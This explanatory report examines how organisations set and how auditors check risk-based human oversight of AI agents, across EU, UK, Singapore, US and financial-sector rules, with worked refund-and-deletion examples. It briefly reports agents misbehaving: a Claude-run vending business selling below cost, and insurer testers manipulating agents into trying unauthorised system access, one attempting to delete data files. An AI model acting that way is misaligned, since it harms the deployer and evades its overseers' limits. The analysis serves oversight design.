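# Auditing Risk-Based Human Oversight of AI Agents Across Organisations

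## AI agents, graded oversight and why deployers' rules differ

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps, planning and taking actions through software tools. Businesses use agents for tasks such as writing software, answering customers and handling purchases. A person can decide whether to act on a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent that makes a mistake may already have sent a payment. Laws and official guidance therefore increasingly call for organisations to match human oversight to risk, with little oversight of routine actions and human approval for serious or irreversible ones. Most let each organisation decide which actions are serious, so two organisations can run the same agent under very different rules and both claim to comply. Regulators and auditors then have to compare rules written in different words for different businesses.

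There is no settled definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges this and instead describes features that agents commonly share: some independence in planning, deciding and acting over multiple steps. In practice, an agent differs from a chatbot by working in a loop. It plans, acts, looks at the result and adjusts until it has finished or needs a person. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrates this with receipts from a business trip. A user asks Claude to submit them, and Claude transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, chooses a category and files the claim through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, Claude may stop to ask whether it should fetch the expense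 policy from the shared drive, and then try again.

### What an agent can do, and how freely it decides

The language model inside an agent cannot act on the outside world directly. To use a tool, such as a database query or a payment, it outputs a request known as a tool call, which other software reads and carries out. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a post from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, gives this as the reason to place controls at the tool call, where software can block an action regardless of the model's output.

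Tools and permissions thus determine what an agent can do. Without tools, in Anthropic's example, Claude can read the receipt but not file it. IMDA calls the range of actions open to an agent its action-space. Permissions matter as much as tools, since an agent can damage a customer database only if it has permission to write to it. Some agents have no clear list of tools. A computer-use agent operates a browser and a desktop by clicking and typing, so it can do nearly anything a person could do at the same screen, and a deployer will struggle to list its actions in advance.

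How freely an agent decides is a separate matter, usually called autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. One of their examples is an agent that can do very little, because its only tool is a calculator, but has high autonomy because it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. Another agent may have many tools and still ask its user before using them. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, and that a more capable agent need not have more.

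IMDA lists the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions among the factors that determine how bad an error would be, and the agent's autonomy among those that determine how likely an error is. A firm worried about its agent deleting records can remove the delete tool or require the agent to ask before using it. An auditor who reads only the approval rules cannot tell whether they omit deletion because the firm forgot it or because the agent has no means of deleting anything.

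### Who builds, who uses, who checks

A provider builds or sells an agent, and a deployer is the organisation that uses it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the European Union's AI Act divides duties among providers of the underlying model, providers of the system built on it, and deployers. A company that builds an agent for its own staff is both provider and deployer. The regulator is the public authority that enforces the law. The Act divides enforcement between national market surveillance authorities and the EU's AI Office. An auditor checks a deployer's practice against a rule and may come from the deployer's own audit department, an outside firm or the regulator.

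Deployers set most oversight rules. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to that year's *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, give developers the task of building the mechanisms through which an agent pauses and asks for human input. Deployers then choose the forms of oversight and calibrate them to the action. Providers supply defaults, but customers can change them. For example, Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's case studies, asks for approval before it edits a file or runs a command, and each user or organisation can relax those settings for a project it considers low-risk. Two customers of the same product may therefore have quite different rules, even if both use it normally.

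### Oversight modes and the rule that assigns them

Oversight of an agent's action takes one of four forms, called oversight modes. Under approval, the agent stops and a person decides whether the action goes ahead. Under live monitoring, the agent proceeds while a person watches and can stop it. Under review afterwards, the agent acts alone and a person later examines the log or a sample of it. Under a ban, only a person may take the action.

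Products combine these oversight modes. Bengio and colleagues describe how OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asked its user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. They also list AI-assisted oversight, in which an AI system helps a person supervise the agent. This changes who reviews the agent's actions but doesn't determine when they are reviewed, so it can be used with any of the modes.

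AI agent systems differ in how much a single approval covers. In CodeBuddy, permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can hold permanently for a project. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a Plan Mode in which the user approves the whole plan before the agent starts. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule under which each completed money transfer uses up its approval, so the next transfer needs a new one. When two firms both write "requires approval", one may mean a new decision every time and the other a permission granted months earlier.

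A graded oversight rule assigns each kind of agent action an oversight mode according to its risk. It helps to think of it as a function:

*rule(action) = oversight mode*

The rule assigns an oversight mode to each action based on its details, such as the amount and the recipient. Dayos, an automation company that IMDA profiles, uses such a rule for its internal IT help desk. It scored every type of ticket on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review at each step was realistic. For about 60% of tickets, such as password resets and access requests, the agent acts without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve any action first. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and permission modifications.

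This rule is clear by the standards of the field, but applying it still takes judgement. Granting an access request closely resembles modifying a permission, yet the first is in the loosest tier and the second in the strictest, so the level of oversight depends heavily on how the ticket is labelled. Whether review is realistic depends partly on Dayos's staff, so a firm with fewer engineers could score the same ticket differently and end up with a looser mode.

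Some deployers write the function as code. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a refund tool that only a user called John may operate, for refunds of "$500 or less". The software takes in a request and returns allow or deny, and it denies anything that no policy permits. This function has the same form, but only two outputs. The example's code mistakenly tests whether the amount is less than 500, so John cannot refund exactly $500, even though the stated requirement says he can. Anyone can find this error by putting 500 into the function, but they could not run that test on a rule written only in a policy manual.

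A function must also return something for every input, including actions its author never thought of. IMDA suggests denial by default when an agent attempts a new kind of action that no approval policy covers. A rule that checks each action separately can also miss the combined effect of many small actions. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that when Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine, it repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A limit on the size of a single sale would have allowed most of this. The remedy is to give the function the history of earlier actions as well as the current one. In one of AWS's examples, a rule blocks transfers once their total within five minutes reaches 3,000, so with transfers of 1,000 each, the third fails. This cap applies only within one session, so a caller who controls the session's identifier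 can avoid it by starting a new session.

### Why nobody approves every step

A rule that returned "approval" for every action would be the simplest, but it would take too much of reviewers' time. If an agent makes 300 tool calls to finish a job and a reviewer needs 20 seconds for each, the job takes 100 minutes to review. Fifty such jobs a day would take more than 83 hours, which is full-time work for about ten people. Bengio and colleagues call approval of each action impossible once chains of actions grow long enough, and IMDA calls continuous oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. People also tire of prompts and start to click through them, which makes their approvals less reliable.

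In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers used Claude to classify close to a million tool calls by the company's customers. Claude found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude tended to see human involvement where there was none. In Claude Code, newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent as it works.

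Anthropic infers that a legal duty to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The arithmetic holds even though Anthropic sells agents, and so has a stake in that conclusion, and even though software is an easy case. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but there is no comparable check for a refund to the wrong customer.

A graded rule lets reviewers concentrate on the actions where review matters most. In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, the job with 300 tool calls would contain two or three such actions, few enough for a person to review properly. But the share varies widely between kinds of work. Nearly half of the calls in the sample came from software engineering, whereas a customer service agent spends most of its time emailing customers, which is Anthropic's own example of an irreversible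 action.

### Firms A and B

Suppose two firms run the same customer-service agent, which can issue refunds, change addresses, send emails and delete records. Firm A requires a person to approve refunds above 500 euros but lets the agent delete records without approval. Firm B requires a person to approve every deletion, but only refunds above 5,000 euros. In both firms, the agent takes actions that don't need approval on its own, and staff review the log afterwards.

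| Action | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Refund up to 500 euros | Review afterwards | Review afterwards |
| Refund above 500 and up to 5,000 euros | Approval | Review afterwards |
| Refund above 5,000 euros | Approval | Approval |
| Change of address | Review afterwards | Review afterwards |
| Email to a customer | Review afterwards | Review afterwards |
| Deletion of a record | Review afterwards | Approval |

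One natural way to judge which firm is stricter is to compare their rules action by action. Under this test, a rule is at least as strict as another if it assigns an equally strict or stricter mode to every action. Software can make this comparison for rules written as code. AWS describes a tool that compares two versions of a rule set and reports, for each action, whether the new version is equivalent or more permissive. The test cannot rank these two firms, because Firm B is more permissive on refunds between 500 and 5,000 euros and Firm A is more permissive on deletions. Their rules do not differ on any other action.

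Ranking the two firms by strictness requires weighing refunds against deletions, and one way is to count approvals. Suppose that in one month each firm handles 400 refunds in the disputed band, averaging 1,500 euros, and 50 deletions. Firm A's staff would have to approve 400 actions that Firm B lets through, and Firm B's staff would have to approve 50 that Firm A lets through. By this count, Firm A is much stricter.

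Counting losses can give the opposite answer. Suppose that one refund in a hundred is wrong and the money is never recovered, that one deletion in fifty is wrong, and (generously) that a reviewer would catch every error. Firm B then pays out four bad refunds, totalling 6,000 euros, that Firm A would have stopped, and Firm A loses one record that Firm B would have kept. Which rule is riskier depends partly on whether Firm A has a backup, which neither firm's rule mentions. If it does, restoring the record costs perhaps 40 euros for an hour of somebody's time, and Firm B's rule is riskier. If it doesn't, and the record was the only proof in a dispute worth 10,000 euros, Firm A's rule is riskier.

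Pricing the lost record in euros also ignores who bears the loss. Firm B pays for its own bad refunds, but the missing record may leave a customer unable to prove a purchase. The limits of 500 and 5,000 euros also mean little by themselves. A shoe shop will rarely refund more than 500 euros, while a dealer in machine parts may do so every day, so the same sensible calculation could produce either limit. An auditor could reasonably argue that either firm is stricter until both state, in the same terms, how much harm an error would do and to whom, whether anyone could undo it, and why they chose their limits.

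## What laws and regulators require, and what they leave to the deployer

For most businesses, no law specifies when an AI agent must stop and wait for a person. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, but its oversight rules cover only certain uses and leave most details open. Financial regulators and the government of Singapore have written guidance specifically about agents. It covers far more of what agents do, but lets each firm decide which actions are serious and how large a payment must be to need approval.

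### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's oversight rules apply only to high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, or if its intended use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and running critical infrastructure. Issuing refunds and deleting customer records are not listed, so Firms A and B have no duties under these rules. Because the test is what a system is for, even an agent that can wipe a company's database may fall outside the rules.

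The EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs, through measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build those measures into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust its output too readily, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. With one exception, Article 14 doesn't specify how often the person must use these powers or before which actions.

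Under Article 26, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if the system appears to endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer remains free to organise its own staff and resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. The provider is meant to make the first decision about oversight, but when its instructions are vague, such as "review outputs where appropriate", the deployer has to make that decision in practice.

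Many firms will be both provider and deployer. If a company sets a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants, Article 25 makes that company the provider of a high-risk system. It then has to design the oversight as well as staff it.

If a provider's instructions call only for "regular review by a trained recruiter", two employers can oversee the same recruitment agent very differently and both claim to have met Article 26 of the EU AI Act. Suppose a bank and a supermarket chain each use the agent to screen 1,000 applications, and it rejects 900 for each. At the bank, a recruiter approves every rejection before it goes out, which takes 30 hours at two minutes each. The supermarket sends the rejections straight away, and a recruiter reviews one in twenty afterwards, which takes an hour and a half. If 2% of the rejections are mistakes, the bank's recruiter has a chance to catch all 18, while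 the supermarket's will see about one.

The exception is Article 14(5), which covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule specifies the action, the oversight mode and the number of reviewers, so an auditor can check it by counting the reviewers who confirmed each match. The rule does not apply where EU or national law considers two reviewers disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, which are the fields in which authorities are most likely to use such systems.

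Two further documents may narrow the meaning of "commensurate". Article 96 requires the European Commission to write guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, including Article 14. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are also drafting a standard, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. The law presumes that a provider who follows such a standard complies with the requirements it covers, but only once the EU's Official Journal has listed the standard. Even then, the standard is unlikely to settle which actions of a particular agent need approval, because it has to suit both exam marking and power grids.

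Deployers of a high-risk system must keep the logs it generates, to the extent they control them, for at least six months. Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that score credit or price life and health insurance must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, and notify the authority of the results. Their assessment must describe how they will carry out human oversight, which is the closest the Act comes to requiring a deployer to write down its oversight rule.

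### Automated decisions about people

The supermarket has a more immediate problem with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and covers every sector. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by a machine alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. There are several exceptions, such as explicit consent, but a firm that relies on consent must still let the person contest the decision and have a human look at it. Reviewing one rejection in twenty afterwards leaves the other nineteen fully automated.

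The GDPR itself sets a threshold for human involvement, though a vague one. The EU's data protection authorities state in guidelines that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Whether a decision's effect is "similarly significant" depends on the case.

This test can differ greatly from a deployer's own, as Firms A and B show. Both require approval before the agent pays a large refund, because a wrong payment costs the firm money, but neither requires it before the agent refuses one. Wrongly refusing a refund of 4,000 euros might well have a significant effect on a customer with a low income, yet no person at either firm would see the case before the refusal went out. An auditor who read only the firms' tables of actions would miss this, because the tables do not list refusing a refund.

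California has gone further in defining what a reviewer must do. Its privacy regulator completed rules on automated decision-making in September 2025, and businesses already using such technology must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions about lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A business is exempt from them if a human is involved in the decision. To count as involved, the reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A manager who approves 200 agent recommendations in ten minutes would struggle to show that they had analysed any of them.

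Both laws concern decisions about individuals. An agent that overwrites a firm's accounts or pays the wrong supplier can do great damage without making such a decision.

### Financial regulators

The guidance for banks and insurers deals with such actions directly. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities, but its decisions have no legal force. On 10 June 2026 it published a consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which offers a "menu" of 12 practices. Large, complex and highly connected institutions may need more robust versions, and smaller firms with low-risk uses can adopt only the practices relevant to them.

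The draft lists six forms of human oversight, which do not correspond exactly to the four oversight modes. "Human-in-the-loop" means that a person approves every decision, which the FSB considers suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim. "Human-on-the-loop" means that a person steps in periodically or when needed, such as when a chatbot detects that a customer is frustrated. "Human-in-command" is meant for highly autonomous systems such as agents, and people set the limits and decide how much autonomy to allow. That amounts to writing a graded oversight rule, so a firm that reports having a human in command has not told an auditor which mode applies to any particular action. The remaining forms are AI-assisted monitoring, a kill switch and a right for customers to appeal.

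For agents, the draft describes institutions defining which actions they prohibit and which need human approval. Approval is for high-risk actions and steps outside the scope that people originally gave the agent, so much depends on how the firm words that scope. Offering a refund is outside the scope of an agent whose task is to answer questions about deliveries, and so needs a person's approval, but it is within scope if the task is to resolve complaints. The draft also describes a separate control for payments, in which one or two people approve transactions "above a certain value". The FSB doesn't specify the value, so Firm A's threshold of 500 euros, Firm B's of 5,000 and even one of 50,000 would all fit.

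The draft also gives firms good reasons to change their rules or to differ from one another. It suggests triggers for changing the form of oversight as an agent's performance changes, so an action taken in March may have been subject to a different form of oversight than today's policy requires. A firm that cannot get enough information from an outside provider can compensate with closer oversight, including stricter approval for certain actions, so two banks could run the same agent under different rules only because one negotiated better documentation.

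The FSB's final guidance, issued on 15 October 2026, strengthened the recommendations on agents, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report. It now recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and oversee higher-risk uses more intensively. The FSB cited feedback on the draft, financial firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve. The revisions also cover documentation, transparency and third-party risk. The practices remain voluntary, as DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) notes. In one case study in the final report, a large life insurer's testers manipulated AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no authority to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

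The new wording is easier to check than a general call for proportionate oversight because a trigger has to be in place before the agent reaches it. "Refunds above 500 euros" is a clear trigger, unlike "unusual refunds". The firm still chooses the threshold, however, and whether 500 euros is also *risk-based* depends on how the firm arrived at it.

The FSB also removed a line from the June draft that recommended adapting staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The Express Tribune reports that the FSB replaced it with a warning that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The deletion is relevant to setting thresholds because a firm that thinks of its agent as a clerk may well give it a clerk's limits. For example, a clerk who can refund up to 500 euros without approval and handles 40 refunds a day can wrongly pay out at most 20,000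 euros a day. An agent with the same limit that handles 4,000 refunds a day could wrongly pay out 2 million euros.

Unlike the FSB, national regulators can bind firms. The United Kingdom's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has so far preferred to apply its existing rules. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* reports that the Mills Review, the FCA's long study of the subject, proposed no separate rulebook for AI. In October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of good and poor examples from its supervision and testing programmes. On 24 November it published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

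The regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an AI agent whether the firm built it or bought it, according to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026). Firms have to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and what controls it needs in real time and under stress. The expectations Albu describes do not specify any action or amount that requires a person's approval.

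The British position is no weaker than the FSB's, because the Consumer Duty, a binding set of FCA rules, already requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to their customers. A bank whose agent moves customers' money without approval could breach the duty even if the bank followed its own oversight rule exactly. The difficulty for an auditor is that foreseeable harm is easiest to demonstrate once it has happened. Before then, the firm and the auditor can reasonably disagree about whether a limit is too high.

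The FCA is also preparing for customers to use their own agents. When a customer's agent contacts a bank, the bank has to work out that it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It should also consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all. The customer may have set their own oversight rule, such as telling the agent to ask before spending more than 200 pounds, and the bank has no obvious way of knowing whether the agent asked.

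### Voluntary frameworks in Singapore and the United States

Singapore's framework is the most detailed of these texts on agents. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and presents it as a living document of emerging best practice. It advises deployers to define checkpoints for human approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether the oversight still works. The additions in this version include advice to monitor how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond.

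IMDA calls human approval at a few checkpoints an adapted form of "human-in-the-loop". The FSB's June draft used the same phrase for approval of all decisions. A bank in Singapore that requires approval only at a few checkpoints could therefore report human-in-the-loop oversight to a supervisor who thinks a person approves every decision.

The framework also describes four levels of human involvement. At the closest level, a person reviews and approves every action. When agent and human collaborate, the person approves significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment. When the agent operates and a human approves, the agent works alone until something fails or it reaches a critical step, such as wiping a database or paying out more than a predefined amount. At the loosest level, the agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions later. A 20-euro refund would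 need approval under collaboration but not once the agent operates by itself. The deployer chooses the level and sets the amount.

Some of IMDA's advice leaves less to the firm's judgment. Denial by default, which blocks any action that no policy covers, works the same way in every firm, however the firm rates the risk. But it applies only to actions that the policy omits. Firm A's policy lets the agent delete records without approval, so denial by default would not block those deletions.

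Bengio and colleagues published a set of principles alongside the 2026 Singapore Consensus. The tenth, on human oversight, likewise leaves calibration to deployers, and the principles have no legal force either.

In the United States, the main federal text is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the government's technical standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is voluntary and predates most of today's agents. It calls on organisations to determine and document how much risk they will tolerate, and to define, assess and document their processes for human oversight. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so two firms with opposite tolerances can both follow it, provided each documents its own. An auditor can at least compare the two firms' stated tolerances. NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February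 2026, and the FSB refers to it as one of several bodies still developing best practice for agents.

### Who decides what under each text

In the table, "open" means that the text neither defines the notion nor assigns anyone the task of defining it.

| Text | Binding? | Who defines stakes | Who defines reversibility | Who sets the threshold for human approval | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
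| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The Act, through its list of high-risk uses; then the provider | Open | Provider and deployer; the Act itself for remote biometric identification | Logs for at least six months; a rights assessment from some deployers |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | The law: legal or similarly significant effects on a person | Open | The law: no significant decision by machine alone, with exceptions | The firm must be able to demonstrate compliance |
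| California's rules on automated decisions | Yes, from January 2027 for existing uses | The rules, through a list of significant decisions | Open | The business, which either involves a qualified reviewer or takes on the duties for automated decisions | A risk assessment |
| FSB sound practices | No | The firm | Open | The firm, through clear, risk-based triggers | Documentation and audit trails, as recommended practice |
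| FCA approach to agentic AI | The underlying rules are binding | The firm, subject to the duty to avoid foreseeable harm | Open | The firm | The firm must show that it understands the agent's autonomy, risks and controls |
| IMDA framework, version 1.5 | No | The deployer, using IMDA's risk factors | The deployer | The deployer | Logs and regular audits of human oversight, as recommended practice |
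| NIST risk framework | No | The organisation | Open | The organisation | Documented risk tolerance and oversight processes |

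## What makes an oversight rule auditable

Most laws and guidance let the deployer set the threshold for human approval, so an auditor usually has to audit against a rule the deployer wrote. Some of these rules are impossible to check. A rule is auditable if two outsiders, each given the deployer's records, can decide whether the deployer followed it and would reach the same verdict.

The rule "Staff must consider every large refund carefully" fails the first half of this definition because no log records how carefully somebody thought. "High-stakes actions need approval" fails the second half because two auditors can read the rule and the log correctly and still reach different results. Suppose an agent's log for one month lists 1,000 actions, including 50 payments above 1,000 euros and 150 changes of address, and a person approved only those 50 payments. One auditor takes "high-stakes"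 to mean large payments and reports that the firm followed its rule every time. Another also counts the changes of address, since a fraudster could use one to redirect a parcel, and reports that the firm followed its rule in only 50 of 200 cases.

### Conformity, effectiveness and adequacy

An auditor can assess three things about an oversight rule. Conformity is whether the deployer followed its own rule. Effectiveness is whether the oversight caught the errors it was supposed to catch. Adequacy is whether the rule was strict enough.

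These can differ, as they do at Firms A and B. Staff at Firm A approve refunds above 500 euros but no deletions, while staff at Firm B approve every deletion but only refunds above 5,000 euros. In the same month as before, each firm has 400 refunds between the two limits, including four wrong ones worth 6,000 euros in total, and 50 deletions, one of them wrong. Each firm now also has 20 refunds above 5,000 euros, one of them wrong.

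| | What the auditor compares | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | The log with the firm's rule | A reviewer decided all 420 cases that needed approval | A reviewer decided all 70 cases that needed approval |
| Effectiveness | Reviewers' decisions with the correct ones | Reviewers caught one error out of five | Reviewers caught both errors |
| Adequacy | The rule with an outside standard | One wrong deletion never reached a reviewer | Four wrong refunds, worth 6,000 euros, never reached a reviewer |

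Firm A always followed its rule, but its reviewers approved four of the five bad refunds they saw. Firm B's reviewers made no mistakes, but they saw only two bad refunds, which is too few to prove much. The firm still lost 6,000 euros on refunds that its rule allowed without review.

A firm can also fail on conformity without doing any harm. If a software fault at Firm A let 30 refunds of about 510 euros go out without approval, an auditor should report 30 breaches even if all 30 refunds were correct.

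To check conformity, an auditor needs only the rule and a trustworthy log. An auditor assessing effectiveness also needs to know which actions were wrong. The firm often doesn't know this, so measuring effectiveness requires separate tests of the reviewers. Judging adequacy requires a view on how much loss is acceptable, which a log can't provide.

### What auditors require of a criterion

Accountants also check things other than accounts, such as a company's sustainability report or its compliance with a law. The international standard for this work is ISAE 3000, *Assurance Engagements Other Than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). It requires "suitable criteria", meaning benchmarks an auditor can measure the subject against. The IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one firm might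 measure by the number of complaints resolved to the customer's satisfaction and another by the number of repeat purchases within three months. The same firm could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

The standard lists five characteristics of suitable criteria. The table applies them to two oversight rules.

| Characteristic | What it requires | "High-stakes actions need approval" | "Refunds above 500 euros need approval" |
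|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The result helps readers make decisions | Met | Met, for readers concerned about refunds |
| Completeness | The result omits nothing likely to affect those decisions | Met on paper, since the rule covers every kind of action | Not met: the rule omits deletions and refusals |
| Reliability | Different auditors get reasonably consistent results | Not met | Met, apart from some unusual payments |
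| Neutrality | The result is free from bias | Doubtful: the firm can decide what was high-stakes after seeing the log | Met when applied, though the firm chose the figure |
| Understandability | Readers can understand the result | Doubtful: each reader will imagine different actions | Met |

The vague rule does badly on reliability, and ISAE 3000 explicitly excludes vague descriptions of expectations as criteria. The precise rule does badly on completeness, which a firm can fix by listing the other actions that need approval, such as deleting a record with no backup, and saying what happens to actions not on the list. "High-stakes" can then stay in the policy as the list's heading.

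Even the precise rule leaves it unclear whether approval is needed for two 300-euro refunds on the same order, a 480-euro refund with a 40-euro voucher, or a 450-pound refund. A better version would require a named employee to approve any refund that brings a customer's 30-day total above 500 euros, counting vouchers and converting other currencies at that day's rate. This version is less elegant, but two auditors with the same log would flag the same payments.

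ISAE 3000 also lets an auditor report on one part of a subject when only that part has suitable criteria. A firm with one precise rule about refunds and twenty vague rules about other matters could therefore obtain a clean report on refunds. The auditor may need to state that the report covers only refunds, but a customer who sees only the word "audited" will not know this.

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) adapted these ideas to AI, drawing on their experience of carrying out such audits. Several of them work at BABL AI. In their "criterion audit", an independent auditor checks a system against criteria that are verifiable and specific enough to allow an unambiguous opinion on each. The criteria and at least some of the results must be public.

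The auditor can either test the system directly or check evidence from the firm's own tests. To test the refund rule directly, the auditor would submit a request for 501 euros and see whether the agent stops. Lam and colleagues base their procedures on checking the firm's evidence, partly because auditors who run the tests themselves may be poor judges of how rigorous those tests were. They accept that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. Testing a simple limit like this one directly takes so little effort that an auditor has little reason to skip it.

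### The circularity argument

A rule can meet the standard for reliability and still be far too lax. This leads to an argument that auditing graded oversight is circular:

1. An audit needs a criterion.
2. Under graded oversight, the deployer writes the criterion.
3. An audit establishes only whether the deployer met the criterion.
4. Therefore a deployer with a lax rule passes its audit, provided it follows the rule.

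Suppose Firm B raises its approval limit from 5,000 to 50,000 euros and never pays a refund that large. It now complies with its rule without anyone approving a refund. A competitor that requires approval above 100 euros, and misses three cases out of 2,000, is reported for three breaches. If customers or regulators compare firms by how many breaches they have, each firm can improve its position by loosening its rule.

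The first premise is hard to dispute, since without a criterion two auditors can only exchange opinions. The second holds for most of the law. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines the EU's AI Act and British rules on online platforms, data protection and financial services, and concludes that regulators rely primarily on each firm's own governance to identify risks and put controls in place. Exceptions include the AI Act's requirement that two people confirm a biometric match.

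The argument holds even if deployers act in good faith. Reed and colleagues point out that a model's developer may know of weaknesses that it never discloses to the firms using the model, often because of commercial confidentiality. A firm could set a 50,000-euro limit simply because nobody told it how often the agent misreads invoices.

The third premise is true of an audit of conformity, but ISAE 3000 gives auditors somewhat more room. Under the standard, criteria set by law are presumed suitable, but criteria that a firm has written for the occasion are unsuitable if they would lead to a misleading report. The auditor should also consider who selected the criteria, and the involvement of the report's intended readers counts in their favour. An auditor could refuse to accept a 50,000-euro limit as grounds for certifying Firm B's refunds as "properly overseen". But the auditor could honestly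 sign a report that Firm B followed its policy of seeking approval above 50,000 euros, because nobody who reads the figure would be misled. The conclusion therefore holds in a weaker form, in which the lax firm passes but the pass is worth little.

Hiring a more independent auditor doesn't help. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade an audit's independence on three scales: who controls the auditor, how far any AI tools used in the audit share components with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. They warn that a high grade on a badly designed audit "buys only well-attested irrelevance", which fairly describes even a fully independent audit of Firm B's new limit.

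### Replies to the argument

One response is to set a legal minimum, so that the deployer doesn't write the whole criterion. If the law required approval for every refund above 1,000 euros, Firm B's limit would fail whatever its policy said. But the firm would still write the rest of the rule, and it might relabel some refunds as "goodwill credits" to avoid the requirement. A single figure would also suit some businesses better than others, so it matters who sets it and how.

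A regulator could instead require each deployer to justify its rule. Suppose it asks Firm B to defend its original limit of 5,000 euros. Lowering the limit to 500 would send another 400 refunds a month to reviewers. At five minutes each and 40 euros an hour, the reviews would cost about 1,330 euros. The errors among those refunds cost 6,000 euros, so the lower limit saves money if reviewers prevent more than about 22% of that loss. Firm B can therefore defend its original limit if reviewers would prevent only 20% of the loss, saving 1,200 euros, but not if they would prevent half, saving 3,000 euros.

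Besides conformity, the auditor can now check the figures in Firm B's calculation, using the log and later complaints to find out whether one refund in a hundred is actually wrong, and tests to measure how many errors reviewers catch. A judgement about adequacy can also depend on effectiveness, because a stricter rule wastes money if reviewers approve everything. However, Firm B chooses what the calculation includes. It counts only its own money and leaves out the customers whom the agent wrongly refused.

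Publishing the criteria lets outsiders see what a lax firm had to meet, even though the firm still passes its audit. ISAE 3000 already requires criteria to be available to a report's intended readers, though not necessarily to the public. For agents, full publication also helps fraudsters, because one who knows that Firm A reviews refunds above 500 euros will ask for 499. Publication works only if deployers publish the criteria and someone can act on what they read. New York City has tested this with hiring software.

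### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an automated employment decision tool, such as software that scores job applicants, unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

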